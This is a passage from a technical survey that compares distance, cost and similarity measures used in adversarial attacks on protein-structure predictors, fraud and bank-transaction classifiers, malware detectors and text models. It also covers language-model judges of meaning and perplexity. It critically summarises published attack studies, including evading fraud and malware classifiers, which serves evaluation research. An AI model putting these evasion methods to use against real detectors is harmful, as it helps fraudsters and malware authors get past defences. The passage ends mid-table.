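Unchanged residues contribute zero, so this is a weighted Hamming distance. Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of AlphaFold*, show how much it can differ from a plain count. They altered four neighbouring residues of a viral protein in several ways. In the usual one-letter codes for amino acids, two of the alterations work out like this:

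| Original residues | New residues | Cost of each replacement | BLOSUM62 distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V K I D | I R V P | 1, 3, 1, 7 | 12 | 4 |
| P F G W | W A Y K | 11, 8, 9, 14 | 42 | 4 |

Replacing valine (V) with isoleucine (I) adds only 1 to the distance because the two often replace each other in nature. Tryptophan (W) is rarely replaceable, so changing it to lysine (K) adds 14. The distance is not symmetric. Replacing tryptophan with alanine (A) adds 14, but the reverse adds 7, because an unchanged tryptophan scores 11 in the matrix and an unchanged alanine scores 4.

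Both studies used this distance to attack models that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Because the output is a shape instead of a label, the attacker tries to change the predicted shape as much as possible. To measure the change, the researchers superimpose the shapes predicted for the original and altered sequences and compute the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a typical distance between matching residues, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre).

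Jha and colleagues attacked RoseTTAFold on ten proteins, with a BLOSUM62 limit of 20. The predicted shape moved by as little as 0.119 Å for one protein and as much as 34.162 Å for another. Alkhouri and colleagues attacked AlphaFold on 111 proteins linked to COVID-19, with the same limit and at most five changed residues. For each protein, they drew 20 random sequences within these limits and kept the one that moved the predicted shape most. The average RMSD was 14.78 Å. The shares of residues that stayed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their original place averaged only about 35%.

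Random sampling is a weak attack, but even 20 samples took most of a day per protein on average. Alkhouri and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no fast method solves every case unless P = NP. Their proof builds an artificial network that counts the graph links between the positions the attacker changes. Each change uses 6 units of the attacker's budget, so a budget of 6k allows k changes, and the output moves far enough only if all k positions are linked to one another. Finding such a group is the clique problem, which is NP-complete. Since the network is artificial, the theorem doesn't show that AlphaFold itself is hard to attack.

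Alkhouri and colleagues tested six proteins with the distance set to exactly 20, 30 or 40 and at most five residues changed. The average RMSD was 17.0, 19.1 and 21.8 Å respectively, so doubling the distance from 20 to 40 increased the distortion by only 28%.

These count as model failures only if the protein's true shape stays the same. It probably does in most cases. Both papers cite earlier findings that natural proteins sharing half their residues usually have shapes that match within about 1 Å, and changing five residues out of 300 leaves more than 98% the same. But small changes occasionally refold a real protein, and an attacker searching for damaging changes might find those exceptions. Both attacks compare one prediction with another, so they cannot rule this out.

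The original prediction also has to be correct, and some were not. Jha and colleagues could check the predictions for eight of their ten proteins against experimentally determined shapes. The prediction that moved furthest under attack, by 34 Å, was already 37 Å from the true shape. Across the eight proteins, the correlation between movement under attack and original error was 0.917. The attack is therefore useful as a warning that a prediction may be wrong, but for the proteins with the largest movements it provides little evidence about whether a small change can spoil a correct prediction.

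Other researchers count changed residues without weighting them. *AF2-Mutation* (2023) reports that changing three residues was enough to dramatically alter AlphaFold2's predicted structure for certain proteins. Changing three residues could produce a BLOSUM62 distance of 3 or of more than 40, so this result is hard to compare with one obtained under a distance limit of 20.

### The attacker's cost in money

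For fraud, a natural weight is what the change costs the attacker. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that similarity is often the wrong test for tables of customer or transaction data. It is unclear whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a "small" change, but it certainly has a price. They add up the price of each changed field:

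c(x, x′) = the sum over all fields i of c_i(x_i, x′_i).

The price of a change can depend on its direction and needn't be proportional to its size. In the loan data, for example, an applicant can raise their credit score by paying to share someone else's good credit. Each deal costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the applicant's score and the maximum of 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first increase is five times as large.

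For a dataset of about 600,000 card payments, Kireev and colleagues set the cost of changing the device type at $0.10, the email domain at $0.20 and the payment card type at $20, based partly on darknet prices. Changing the card type therefore costs far more than changing both the device type and the email domain ($0.30), although it is one edit rather than two. Their attack succeeded on an average of 45% of correctly classified payments across three types of model with a budget of $10, and 57% with a budget of $30.

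They also report 68% with no limit on spending, which is hard to explain because the three changes together cost $20.30, which a $30 budget already covers. Broader versions of the same search, which keep 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one, reached only 56% and 57% without a limit. The lower figure is probably correct.

Measuring cost in money also lets us compare it with the attack's reward. Kireev and colleagues define the attacker's utility as the gain from a successful attack minus its cost, and use the payment amount as the gain. Against one neural network, the average successful attack made a profit of $125. A single spending limit for all payments doesn't account for the fact that a fraudster would pay $20 for a new card to get a $2,000 payment through, but not a $10 one.

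Kireev and colleagues argue that any feasible and affordable change that gets the attacker what they want is a threat, even if it also changes the correct label. This is convincing for a stolen card, since the payment remains fraudulent whichever phone the thief uses. It is less convincing for loans, where the fields an applicant can change include income, at a price of $1 for each extra dollar. An applicant who really earns more may have become a better borrower, in which case the model's output should change.

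The prices are rough estimates, but a defender doesn't need exact ones. If a model resists every attack that costs up to $10 by a low estimate of the prices, it also resists every attack that actually costs up to $10. For sequences, one could price each added purchase the same way, perhaps minus the value of the goods to the client.

### Changes the attacker is able to make

Some edits are impossible. A bank client, for example, can't erase an old purchase. Token weights can rule out deletions and replacements by making their weights infinite, but they don't restrict where insertions go. If new purchases can only be added at the end, a separate rule must require the altered history to begin with the whole original.

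A running program asks the operating system to do things such as open a file or send data, and the ordered list of these system calls is the program's trace. Some security tools use traces to classify programs as malicious or harmless. An attacker can add harmless calls almost anywhere in a malicious program, such as reading a file and ignoring its contents, but removing the calls that encrypt the victim's files would defeat the purpose of ransomware. In the simplest case, the attacker only adds calls, so the altered trace contains all the original calls in their original order, and the edit distance is the number of calls added.

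The number of added calls can be a poor guide to the attacker's effort. One new line of code inside a loop that runs 10,000 times adds 10,000 calls to the trace. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, describe two ways to state the attacker's problem. In the first, the attacker changes the model's input directly, keeps it as close as possible to the original, and must satisfy a list of rules about which inputs can exist. In the second, the attacker changes the real object z, such as a program, through a series of permitted transformations T, and

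minimises the number of transformations in T, subject to H(φ(T(z))) = t and T(z) satisfying the rules.

Here φ converts the object into the model's input, H is the model, and t is the label the attacker wants. Under this definition, the extra line of code counts as one change, no matter how many calls it adds to the trace.

Following the rules takes a lot of computing time. Dyrmishi and colleagues timed attacks on malware classifiers that examine program files, not traces. An attack that modifies working Windows programs needed 45.3 seconds for each adversarial example, while a standard attack that ignores the rules and shifts the input numbers needed 0.002 seconds. They then tested whether training a model on the quickly made, unrealistic examples would protect it against realistic attacks. This worked well for detecting networks of hijacked computers, but brought little or no benefit for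 malware.

To find out why, they needed a distance they could compare across different kinds of data. They divided the distance between the original and the altered example by the distance from the original to the nearest real example that the model correctly gives the label the attacker wants. A value of 1 means the altered example is as far from the original as that real example is. For malware, the unrealistic attacks moved examples a much shorter distance than the realistic ones did, and in different directions. Being close to the original in the model's input space therefore didn't make an example similar to anything an attacker could produce.

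### The bank-transaction study

In their 2021 study of bank models, Fursov and colleagues tested replacing existing transactions and adding new ones. They used four datasets from three financial institutions. Two tasks, Age 1 and Age 2, are to predict which of four age groups a client belongs to. The other two are to predict whether a client will leave the bank and whether a borrower will default. The average history has 86 transactions for Age 1, 42.5 for Age 2, 48.4 for client leaving and 268 for default. The default figure is doubtful because the paper also lists 3.1 million transactions from 332,216 clients for that dataset, or about nine each.

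In the main tests, the attacker could not see the bank's model. The researchers trained that model on 65% of the data and gave the attacker a substitute trained on the other 35%. The attacker searched for sequences that fooled the substitute, then tried them on the bank's model. Both models were GRUs, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Each result is an average over 1,000 test histories.

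The attacks choose new tokens in two ways. Gradient attacks pick a transaction, move its embedding in the direction that most increases the model's error, and substitute the nearest real token. Sampling attacks hide some transactions, use a language model trained on purchase histories to fill the gaps many times, and keep the most damaging result. Both have an append-only version, which changes only new transactions added at the end of the history.

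| Task and accuracy before attack | Replace, gradient | Replace, sampling | Append, gradient | Append, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1, 56% | 1.79 edits, 51% | 12.87 edits, 55% | 4 edits, 53% | 2 edits, 51% |
| Age 2, 66% | 3.46 edits, 79% | 5.18 edits, 71% | 4 edits, 81% | 2 edits, 75% |
| Client leaving, 67% | 8.69 edits, 53% | 14.78 edits, 31% | 4 edits, 54% | 2 edits, 38% |
| Default, 86% | 8.43 edits, 33% | 5.74 edits, 22% | 6 edits, 56% | 6 edits, 27% |

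The percentages after the edit counts are the shares of predictions that changed. Appending gives an attacker far fewer sequences to choose from, yet the append-only gradient attack changed at least as many predictions as the replacement version on every dataset. On the default data, it changed 56% of predictions, compared with 33% for the replacement version, and used fewer edits. Fursov and colleagues suggest that the end of a sequence has more influence on the predictions of this type of model. If so, changes have the most effect at the end of the sequence, which is the only place a client can easily make them.

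These percentages are not attack success rates in the usual sense. The paper reports "adversarial accuracy", which it describes as the share of examples that the model still classifies correctly, but its formula counts all unchanged predictions, right or wrong. On Age 1, the model misclassified about 44% of clients before any attack. A changed prediction may therefore have gone from wrong to right, and in the two tasks with only two labels, every wrong prediction that changes becomes right.

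The share of predictions left unchanged is not enough to work out the model's true accuracy after an attack. The most effective attack on Age 2, a sampling attack that appends two transactions one at a time, left 12% of predictions unchanged. The model's accuracy after the attack could have been anywhere from 0% to 46%, depending on which predictions those were and what the others changed to.

The paper's headline claim of at least 80% success with two edits or fewer doesn't hold for most of its main results. Of the 23 combinations of attack and dataset in the main test, eight averaged two edits or fewer. Only one of those, the same one-at-a-time attack on Age 2, changed at least 80% of predictions, reaching 88%. Two other attacks reached 80% on Age 2 but needed about 3.5 and 4 edits. On the client-leaving and default data, no attack changed more than 56% of predictions.

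The attacks succeed more often when the attacker can see the target model. With that access, gradient attacks on the two age tasks changed at least 97% of predictions, using an average of 2.1 to 2.7 replacements. On the default data, the replacement attack changed 98% of predictions instead of 33%, with the same average number of edits. Much of the protection in the main test therefore came from the fact that the attacker could not see the model.

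Using a substitute of a different type from the target can weaken the attack further. Four of the five attacks on Age 2 changed only 18% to 22% of predictions when the target was an LSTM, another network that reads items in order, and the substitute was a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns anywhere in the sequence. But with a GRU as the substitute and a convolutional network as the target, appending two transactions changed 91% of predictions on Age 1.

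### Spending limits, realism and detection

Fursov and colleagues also tested whether an attacker has to spend much money. They used the gradient attack to append one transaction of limited amount to each Age 1 history.

| Limit on the amount | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| 300 | 91% |
| 500 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 96% |

They conclude that the amount makes no difference and that the model relies mainly on the type of purchase. The attack does work with small amounts, but "no difference" is too strong, since every limit of 3,000 or more gave a higher figure than every limit of 1,000 or less. The dip at 1,000 is probably due to chance in the search. A limit of 1,000 allows everything an attacker can buy for 500, so a perfect search would never do worse with a higher limit.

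These figures are also much higher than those in the main test, where the same attack appended four transactions to Age 1 histories and changed 53% of predictions, or 100% with full access to the target model. The description of the spending test doesn't specify which model the attacker could see, and full access would explain the gap. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of the amount than about how often one purchase would fool a real bank.

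The researchers used three measures to judge whether the altered histories looked real. The diversity rate is the share of all token types that the attack used, and the repetition rate is the share of added tokens that the client's history already contained. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a sequence a lower probability. On Age 1, the append-only gradient attack did worst on all three. It used only 8% of the token types, and only 11% of the tokens it added were already in the client's history. For the sampling attack that replaces transactions, the figures were 62% and 80%.

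The diversity rate is a weak sign of realism. Purchases drawn at random with every type equally likely scored 99%, while purchases drawn according to their real frequencies scored 37%. The second set looks more like ordinary spending and did much better on the other two measures.

A more direct test is whether a second model can recognise an altered history. Fursov and colleagues trained a detector on equal numbers of real and altered histories, so guessing would be right half the time.

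| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, sampling | 50.0% | 62.3% | 66.1% | 42.2% |
| Replace, gradient | 49.3% | 94.6% | 80.0% | 95.3% |
| Append, sampling | 99.8% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Append, gradient | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 100.0% |

The detector caught nearly all the append-only attacks, which are the ones a client could carry out. It did little better than guessing against the sampling attack that replaces old transactions. On Age 1, that attack made 12.87 edits on average and the detector could not recognise it at all, but it detected two appended purchases 99.8% of the time. The history with two new purchases is much closer to the original by edit distance, but far easier to detect.

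In practice, a detector would see far fewer adversarial histories than honest ones. If one history in 1,000 were adversarial and the detector were right 99% of the time about both kinds, it would raise about ten false alarms for every attack it caught. The researchers also added altered histories with correct labels to the target model's training data. About 15,000 were enough to protect the model against most attacks, but the sampling attack that replaces transactions still worked to some extent.

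## Measuring whether a text keeps its meaning

Edit counts, with or without weights, can't show whether an altered text means the same thing as the original. Adding two letters to "it is legal to park here at night" turns "legal" into "illegal" and reverses the meaning, while replacing "legal" with "lawful" preserves the meaning but takes four character edits. If we count words instead, each change is one edit out of eight. Researchers who attack text models therefore also use similarity scores, several of them borrowed from machine translation, and increasingly ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing.

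### Overlap of words and letters

BLEU compares a translation with a reference translation by counting the short runs of words they share. To compare an altered text with its original, one treats the original as the reference. If p_n is the share of n-word runs in the altered text that also occur in the original, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The factor B lowers the score if the altered text is shorter than the original and is 1 otherwise. In the "illegal" version, 7 of the 8 single words match, as do 5 of the 7 pairs, 3 of the 6 triples and 2 of the 5 runs of four. The product of these shares is 1/8, so BLEU is 0.59. The "lawful" version also scores 0.59, as would a version with any other replacement in that position, because BLEU counts only exact matches. The score also depends on where the change falls. Replacing the last word, "night", with "noon" breaks fewer runs and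 gives 0.84.

METEOR matches single words and also accepts words with the same stem, listed synonyms and listed paraphrases. In its original version, P is the share of the altered text's words that have a match, R is the same share for the original, and m is the number of matched words, which form c unbroken blocks:

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (c/m)³).

The "illegal" version has seven matching words in two blocks, and its METEOR score is 0.86. If the synonym list links "legal" and "lawful", the "lawful" version scores almost 1. METEOR needs such a list for every language, which is a drawback.

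chrF, the character n-gram F-score, counts runs of one to six characters and ignores spaces. Here P is the share of the altered text's runs that occur in the original, averaged over the six lengths, and R is the average share of the original's runs that survive in the altered text. The usual version gives R more weight:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R).

For "illegal", P is 0.83 and R is 0.90, which gives 0.88.

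| Replacement for "legal" | Character edits | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | 2 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| lgeal (a typo) | 2 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| lawful | 4 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

chrF ranks the reversed sentence as the closest of the three, because "illegal" contains the whole of "legal". Only METEOR puts "lawful" first, and only if its list includes the pair. In longer texts, a single reversed word hardly affects any of these scores. One replacement in the middle of a 200-word review leaves BLEU at 0.99.

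### Agreement with human raters

Michel and colleagues tested the three measures against human judgement, using attacks on a French-to-English translation model. Annotators rated pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different meaning, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (essentially the same meaning, and both are well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement.

Each of the 900 French pairs consisted of an original sentence and a version with one to three changed words. In a third of the pairs, the attack could use any replacement word. In another third, it was limited to the ten nearest words in the model's embedding space, and in the rest it swapped letters inside a word. Each of the 1,200 English pairs consisted of a reference translation and the model's output, which came from an altered input in 900 pairs and an original input in 300. The table gives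 the correlation of each measure with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Sentence pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, all 900 | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| French, any replacement word | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| French, nearby replacement word | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| French, swapped letters | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |
| English, all 1,200 | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

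chrF's lead in French is mostly due to typos. BLEU and METEOR treat a scrambled word as missing altogether, but chrF still finds many of its letters, and people can usually read it. This mainly helps chrF to rank typos above word replacements. Within each of the three groups, chrF beats METEOR by only 0.02 to 0.06, compared with 0.15 across all 900 pairs. A study of attacks that only replace words would therefore gain little from choosing chrF over METEOR. In English, where METEOR has better synonym lists, the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

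The choice of metric can also affect which attack looks better. In the tests on German and Czech, the nearby-word replacements scored as closer to the original than the swapped letters under METEOR, but as further from it under chrF.

Even chrF, with a correlation of 0.586, accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.586² = 0.34). When the French pairs are grouped by number of changed words, its correlation is lowest (0.486) for pairs with a single change, the kind attackers most want. Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 0.78, but using that figure as a cut-off would accept "illegal" and reject "lawful" in the parking sentence.

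### Similarity of vectors

Embeddings are vectors, and the usual way to compare two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. This is a problem for antonyms, since "legal" and "illegal" occur in much the same sentences. The adjusted vectors that TextFooler uses push antonyms apart and pull synonyms together.

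Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well these adjusted vectors identify bad replacements in news items. They measured how well a cosine threshold separates each kind of bad replacement from good ones, which they defined as synonyms that fit the sense of the original word. A score of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The vectors scored 0.980 for antonyms and 0.900 for random common words, but only 0.627 for synonyms of a different sense of the word. They scored 0.433 for other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". These forms are usually closer to the original word than a true synonym is, so a stricter threshold favours grammatical errors.

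Attacks that replace words with synonyms often choose a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. The attack PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, but doesn't check which sense the sentence uses. Chiang and Lee classified 26,600 of its replacements and found that only 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms in another sense. These percentages are approximate because a program identified the senses. In one news item about a scientist who had analyzed a politician's blood, PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage".

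BERTScore represents each token by a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. It matches every token in the original to the most similar token in the altered text and averages these similarities to get R. Doing the same in the other direction gives P, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). It can score synonyms as similar without a list, but a single reversed word has little effect on the average. If "legal" becomes "illegal" in an eight-word text, and the two words have a similarity of 0.8 while the other seven still match perfectly, the score is 0.975. In a 200-word text it would be 0.999.

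Sentence embeddings give the whole text one vector. The usual test accepts an altered text x′ if

cos(e(x), e(x′)) ≥ τ,

where e is the embedding model and τ is a chosen threshold. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists the kinds of change that such a test can miss: a negation, a modifier attached to a different word, or a swap of roles, as between "the bank sued the client" and "the client sued the bank". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the trouble with negation to the fact that these scores mainly reflect a text's topic. A negated sentence has the same topic as the original.

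*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the embedding model SONAR, while a negated version scored 0.98, so no threshold could accept the harmless change and reject the negation. That is only one sentence, but Chiang and Lee found the same weakness across thousands of news items. They replaced up to ten words per item and measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the model that most of these attacks use. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and even random common words kept the average at roughly 0.80 or more. The attacks they examined set thresholds from 0.7 to 0.98, commonly around 0.85 or lower.

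Cosine similarity also doesn't behave like a true distance. If distance is 1 minus the cosine, two vectors 45 degrees apart have a distance of 0.29, but two vectors 90 degrees apart have a distance of 1, much more than two 45-degree steps combined. This matters for the attack BAE, which compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. Its similarity threshold of 0.936 allows a turn of about 21 degrees per replacement, so three replacements could in principle lower the similarity with the original to 0.47 if the text is short enough for the encoder to process all at once.

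### What readers make of the altered texts

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about more than 3,000 film and business reviews of up to 50 words. These included originals and versions altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Participants first judged whether a text was positive or negative without seeing its other version. Later they saw adversarial texts beside their originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

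Readers gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the adversarial texts. They therefore mislabeled about 28% of the adversarial texts, and the attacks seem to account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points, since readers also mislabeled about 11% of the originals. The average rating for meaning was only 2.11. The table combines the results for five of the attacks with the thresholds Chiang and Lee list for them.

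| Attack | Source of replacement words | Sentence similarity threshold | Readers give correct label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | language model | 0.936 | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | language model | 0.7 | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| BERT-Attack | language model | 0.7 or lower | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | WordNet | none | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | adjusted word vectors | 0.878 | 85.9% | 2.47 |

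Readers did little better than guessing on texts from BAE, which has the highest threshold in the table, and much better on texts from PWWS, which has no threshold. This may be partly because BAE compares each version with the previous one, but the source of the replacement words probably matters more. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack use a language model to find words that fit the sentence, and "bad" fits into "a good movie" as easily as "great" does. TextFooler's word vectors exclude most antonyms before the sentence threshold applies.

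TextFooler's texts also show that preserving the label is easier than preserving the meaning. Readers labelled them almost as accurately as the originals, but the meaning rating was only 2.47, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". A clumsy or wrong-sense synonym can garble a sentence about a film's plot without making the review any less negative. An attack on a sentiment classifier only has to preserve the label, so a strict test of meaning would reject many valid adversarial texts. The stricter test is more appropriate for a fact-checking model, because almost any detail can affect the verdict.

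Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers gave the correct label, though texts with more changes got lower ratings for meaning. Limiting the number of edits may therefore keep a review closer to its original wording without making readers more likely to label it correctly, at least for short reviews like these.

### Language models as judges

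A language model can compare two texts directly. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) count two questions as equivalent only if a judge model decides that each one entails the other. The judge has to check both directions because a text can entail another that leaves out one of its details. For example, "she parked legally at night" entails "she parked legally", but not the reverse. Running the judge on every candidate would take too much computation in attacks that try thousands of token changes, so in those attacks Sharma and colleagues use embedding similarity during the search and the judge only for the final check.

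To find out whether such a judge is any good, researchers compare it with people, often using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. On 150 examples, the judge that Sharma and colleagues used had a kappa of 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other, which is usually considered substantial agreement.

A single agreement score doesn't show whether a judge accepts too many pairs or too few. *SECA* (2025) presents an attack that rewords multiple-choice questions and uses GPT-4.1-Mini to judge whether the meaning is unchanged. The judge's kappas with two human annotators were 0.735 and 0.629. It accepted every pair that the annotators accepted, but one annotator found that 23% of the pairs it accepted had changed in meaning, and the other found 32%. The paper's main results report an equivalence error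 of 0.00 for the attack. That figure isn't evidence of quality, because GPT-4.1-Mini had already removed every reworded question that it would have marked as an error.

In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) found even more false acceptances. Their attack rewords requests to a model that marks objects in pictures, and they checked 310 reworded requests by hand. With the best of three sets of instructions, the language model Qwen3-32B accepted 94.6% of the valid requests, but only 53.0% of the requests it accepted were valid. These rates imply that 111 of the 310 were valid and that Qwen3-32B accepted 93 of the 199 invalid ones. It tended to accept riddles, such as one that replaced "the sauce" with a long description of something that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish.

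Adding a minimum embedding similarity of 0.825 and a rule against changes to capital letters and final punctuation reduced the wrong acceptances from 93 to 46, but it also excluded 11 valid requests. Embedding similarity is a poor test on its own, but it can catch some of a judge's mistakes. The comparison slightly overstates the judge's errors, because Zinkovich and colleagues count a request with different capitals or punctuation as invalid even if it means the same.

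Judges can also be too strict. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two model judges on 529 reviews that people had been asked to edit to change the opinion of the food or the service. The judges rejected 84% of the edits that failed to change it, but also half of those that succeeded, partly because of awkward wording or other changes in meaning that the human labels didn't cover. When the researchers planted small factual changes in other texts, the judges accepted 52% to 88% of them. The verdict changed on 6% to 14% of accepted pairs when they were shown again in a different order.

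Of the edits that these judges accepted, 94% were correct, a much higher share than in the other two studies. But 83% of all the edits were correct, compared with 36% of the requests in *SPARTA*. How far one can trust an acceptance depends heavily on the share of valid texts among the candidates. If a judge accepts every valid text and 20% of invalid ones, 98% of the texts it accepts will be valid when nine in ten candidates are valid, but only 36% when one in ten is. An attack that produces many bad candidates and keeps searching until one passes is much closer to the second case.

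High agreement with human raters can also be uninformative when nearly every text is valid. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o judged 2,400 samples and found only five failures. Its ratings exactly matched the rounded average of three human raters 83.3% of the time. The weighted kappa was 0.678, not far below the 0.714 among the raters themselves. But a test with so few failures can't show how well the judge recognises them.

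Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) cites research showing that readers can overlook altered details in an otherwise coherent text. It also notes that changing "and" to "or" in a contract can alter what the parties owe each other. Most of the judges in these studies are small or fairly old models. The best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes, but they cost more to run, which matters when an attack must check thousands of candidates.

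### Pairing a judge with edit distance

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM tool that applies 68 kinds of alteration to text, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, most of which should preserve the meaning. To check this, Tran used Llama-3.3-70B as a judge to compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts, with three samples per pair, and also measured each pair's normalised edit distance.

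Edit distance is used alongside the judge because a judge may rate two texts as having the same meaning only because they look almost identical. A large edit distance rules out that explanation. Tran rejected embedding similarity as the second measure because it mostly tracks the judge, with a Spearman correlation (the correlation between the two rankings) of 0.57. Edit distance had a correlation of −0.37 with the judge, which Tran describes as nearly independent.

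The argument is right about paraphrases. The language model's rewrites had a median edit distance of 0.52, so the judge can't have accepted them for looking the same as the originals. But "nearly independent" is too strong for −0.37, which is about two-thirds the size of the correlation that Tran considers redundant. Independence from the judge also doesn't make a measure useful for checking it. Random numbers would be independent too, and two good measures of meaning should agree with each other. The main objection to embedding similarity is that it may share the judge's errors, such as overlooking a negation, and a correlation between the two can't show whether it does.

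The pairing is also least useful where a judge is most likely to be fooled. Changing "legal" to "illegal" in the parking sentence gives a normalised character edit distance of about 0.06. If the judge wrongly accepted that change, the low distance wouldn't expose the mistake, because a harmless typo also gives a low distance. A large distance shows only that the wording changed a lot, not whether the judge missed a change in meaning. In one of Tran's examples, the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The paper cuts off the rest of the rewrite, but it is hard to see how the full question could mean the same thing.

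A control test provides stronger support. On average, the judge gave a "same meaning" verdict to only 15% of alterations that deliberately changed the content, for example by adding hidden instructions, compared with 67% of those meant to preserve it, so it can recognise obvious changes. Tran also takes the judge's low scores for character-level alterations, such as dropped vowels or digits in place of letters, as a sign that it discriminates well. Yet Tran says that a reader can still work out the original text after these changes. If so, the judge was wrong to reject them and mistook a change in appearance for a change in meaning, which is the error that the second measure was supposed to rule out.

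Taking three samples per pair doesn't help much with such errors, because a judge can make the same mistake each time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small language models scored 300 answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters. The other was consistent on 92.3%, with a correlation of 0.340. The human raters' average correlation with one another was 0.967. Tiwari's models were much smaller than Tran's and judged the quality of answers, not whether two texts mean the same.

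Tran reports no comparison with human ratings, and all 313 pairs come from six original texts, a limitation Tran acknowledges. A more convincing test would use many more originals, include small edits that reverse the meaning, and have people decide which pairs are equivalent.

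## Plausibility: whether the altered sequence looks like real data

Plausibility is how much an altered sequence looks like real data of its kind, whatever its distance from the original, so a reader can judge it without seeing the original. *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which HotFlip turned "how did socrates die" into "fear did socrates die", which nobody would write. The paper's own attack, DILMA, which uses a language model to write the altered sequence, produced "how did jaco die", which reads like a normal question, though about someone else. Both are one edit from the original. "What caused the death of socrates" is six word edits away, yet it is natural and asks the same thing as the original.

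Texts with more words replaced tend to seem somewhat less natural. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had people and four attack programs replace words in 170 film reviews, then asked other people to rate how natural the results were. The correlation between the rating and the share of words replaced was −0.31, so the share explains only about a tenth of the variation in ratings.

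### Who sees the input

Plausibility matters when a person or an automatic filter can reject the sequence. A phishing email in garbled English may get past a spam filter but fail to fool its readers. Morris and colleagues point out that the standard depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework could look suspicious in an academic paper.

Plausibility doesn't matter when the audience is on the attacker's side, as with the pirated boxing match or an illegally shared PDF. It also matters little when a sequence goes straight into a model and nobody checks it. Requiring plausible sequences in such a case would exclude attacks that work and make the model look safer than it is.

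### Perplexity

The most common automatic measure is perplexity, which shows how well a language model could have predicted the text one token at a time. For a text of N tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × the sum over all tokens i of log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1))),

where p is the probability the model gives to token w_i after reading the tokens before it. This equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities.

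Suppose the model gives the three tokens of "how did socrates" the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. Their product is 0.001, the cube root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is the inverse, 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens. For "fear did socrates", the probabilities might be 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, which gives a perplexity of 1,000. Only the first token changed, but the other two also became less likely because they now follow an unlikely first token.

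Perplexity averages over tokens, so a single odd word has little effect on it in a long text. If a replacement makes one token 1,000 times less likely and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, perplexity rises tenfold in a three-token text but only 3.5% in a 200-token text.

*EMPRA* (2024) compares attacks that alter a passage so that a search engine ranks it higher, using passages that started between positions 51 and 100. It measures the passages' perplexity with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

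| Attack | Change to the passage | Perplexity | Reached the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 37.3 | – |
| PRADA | replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 94.4 | 3.5% |
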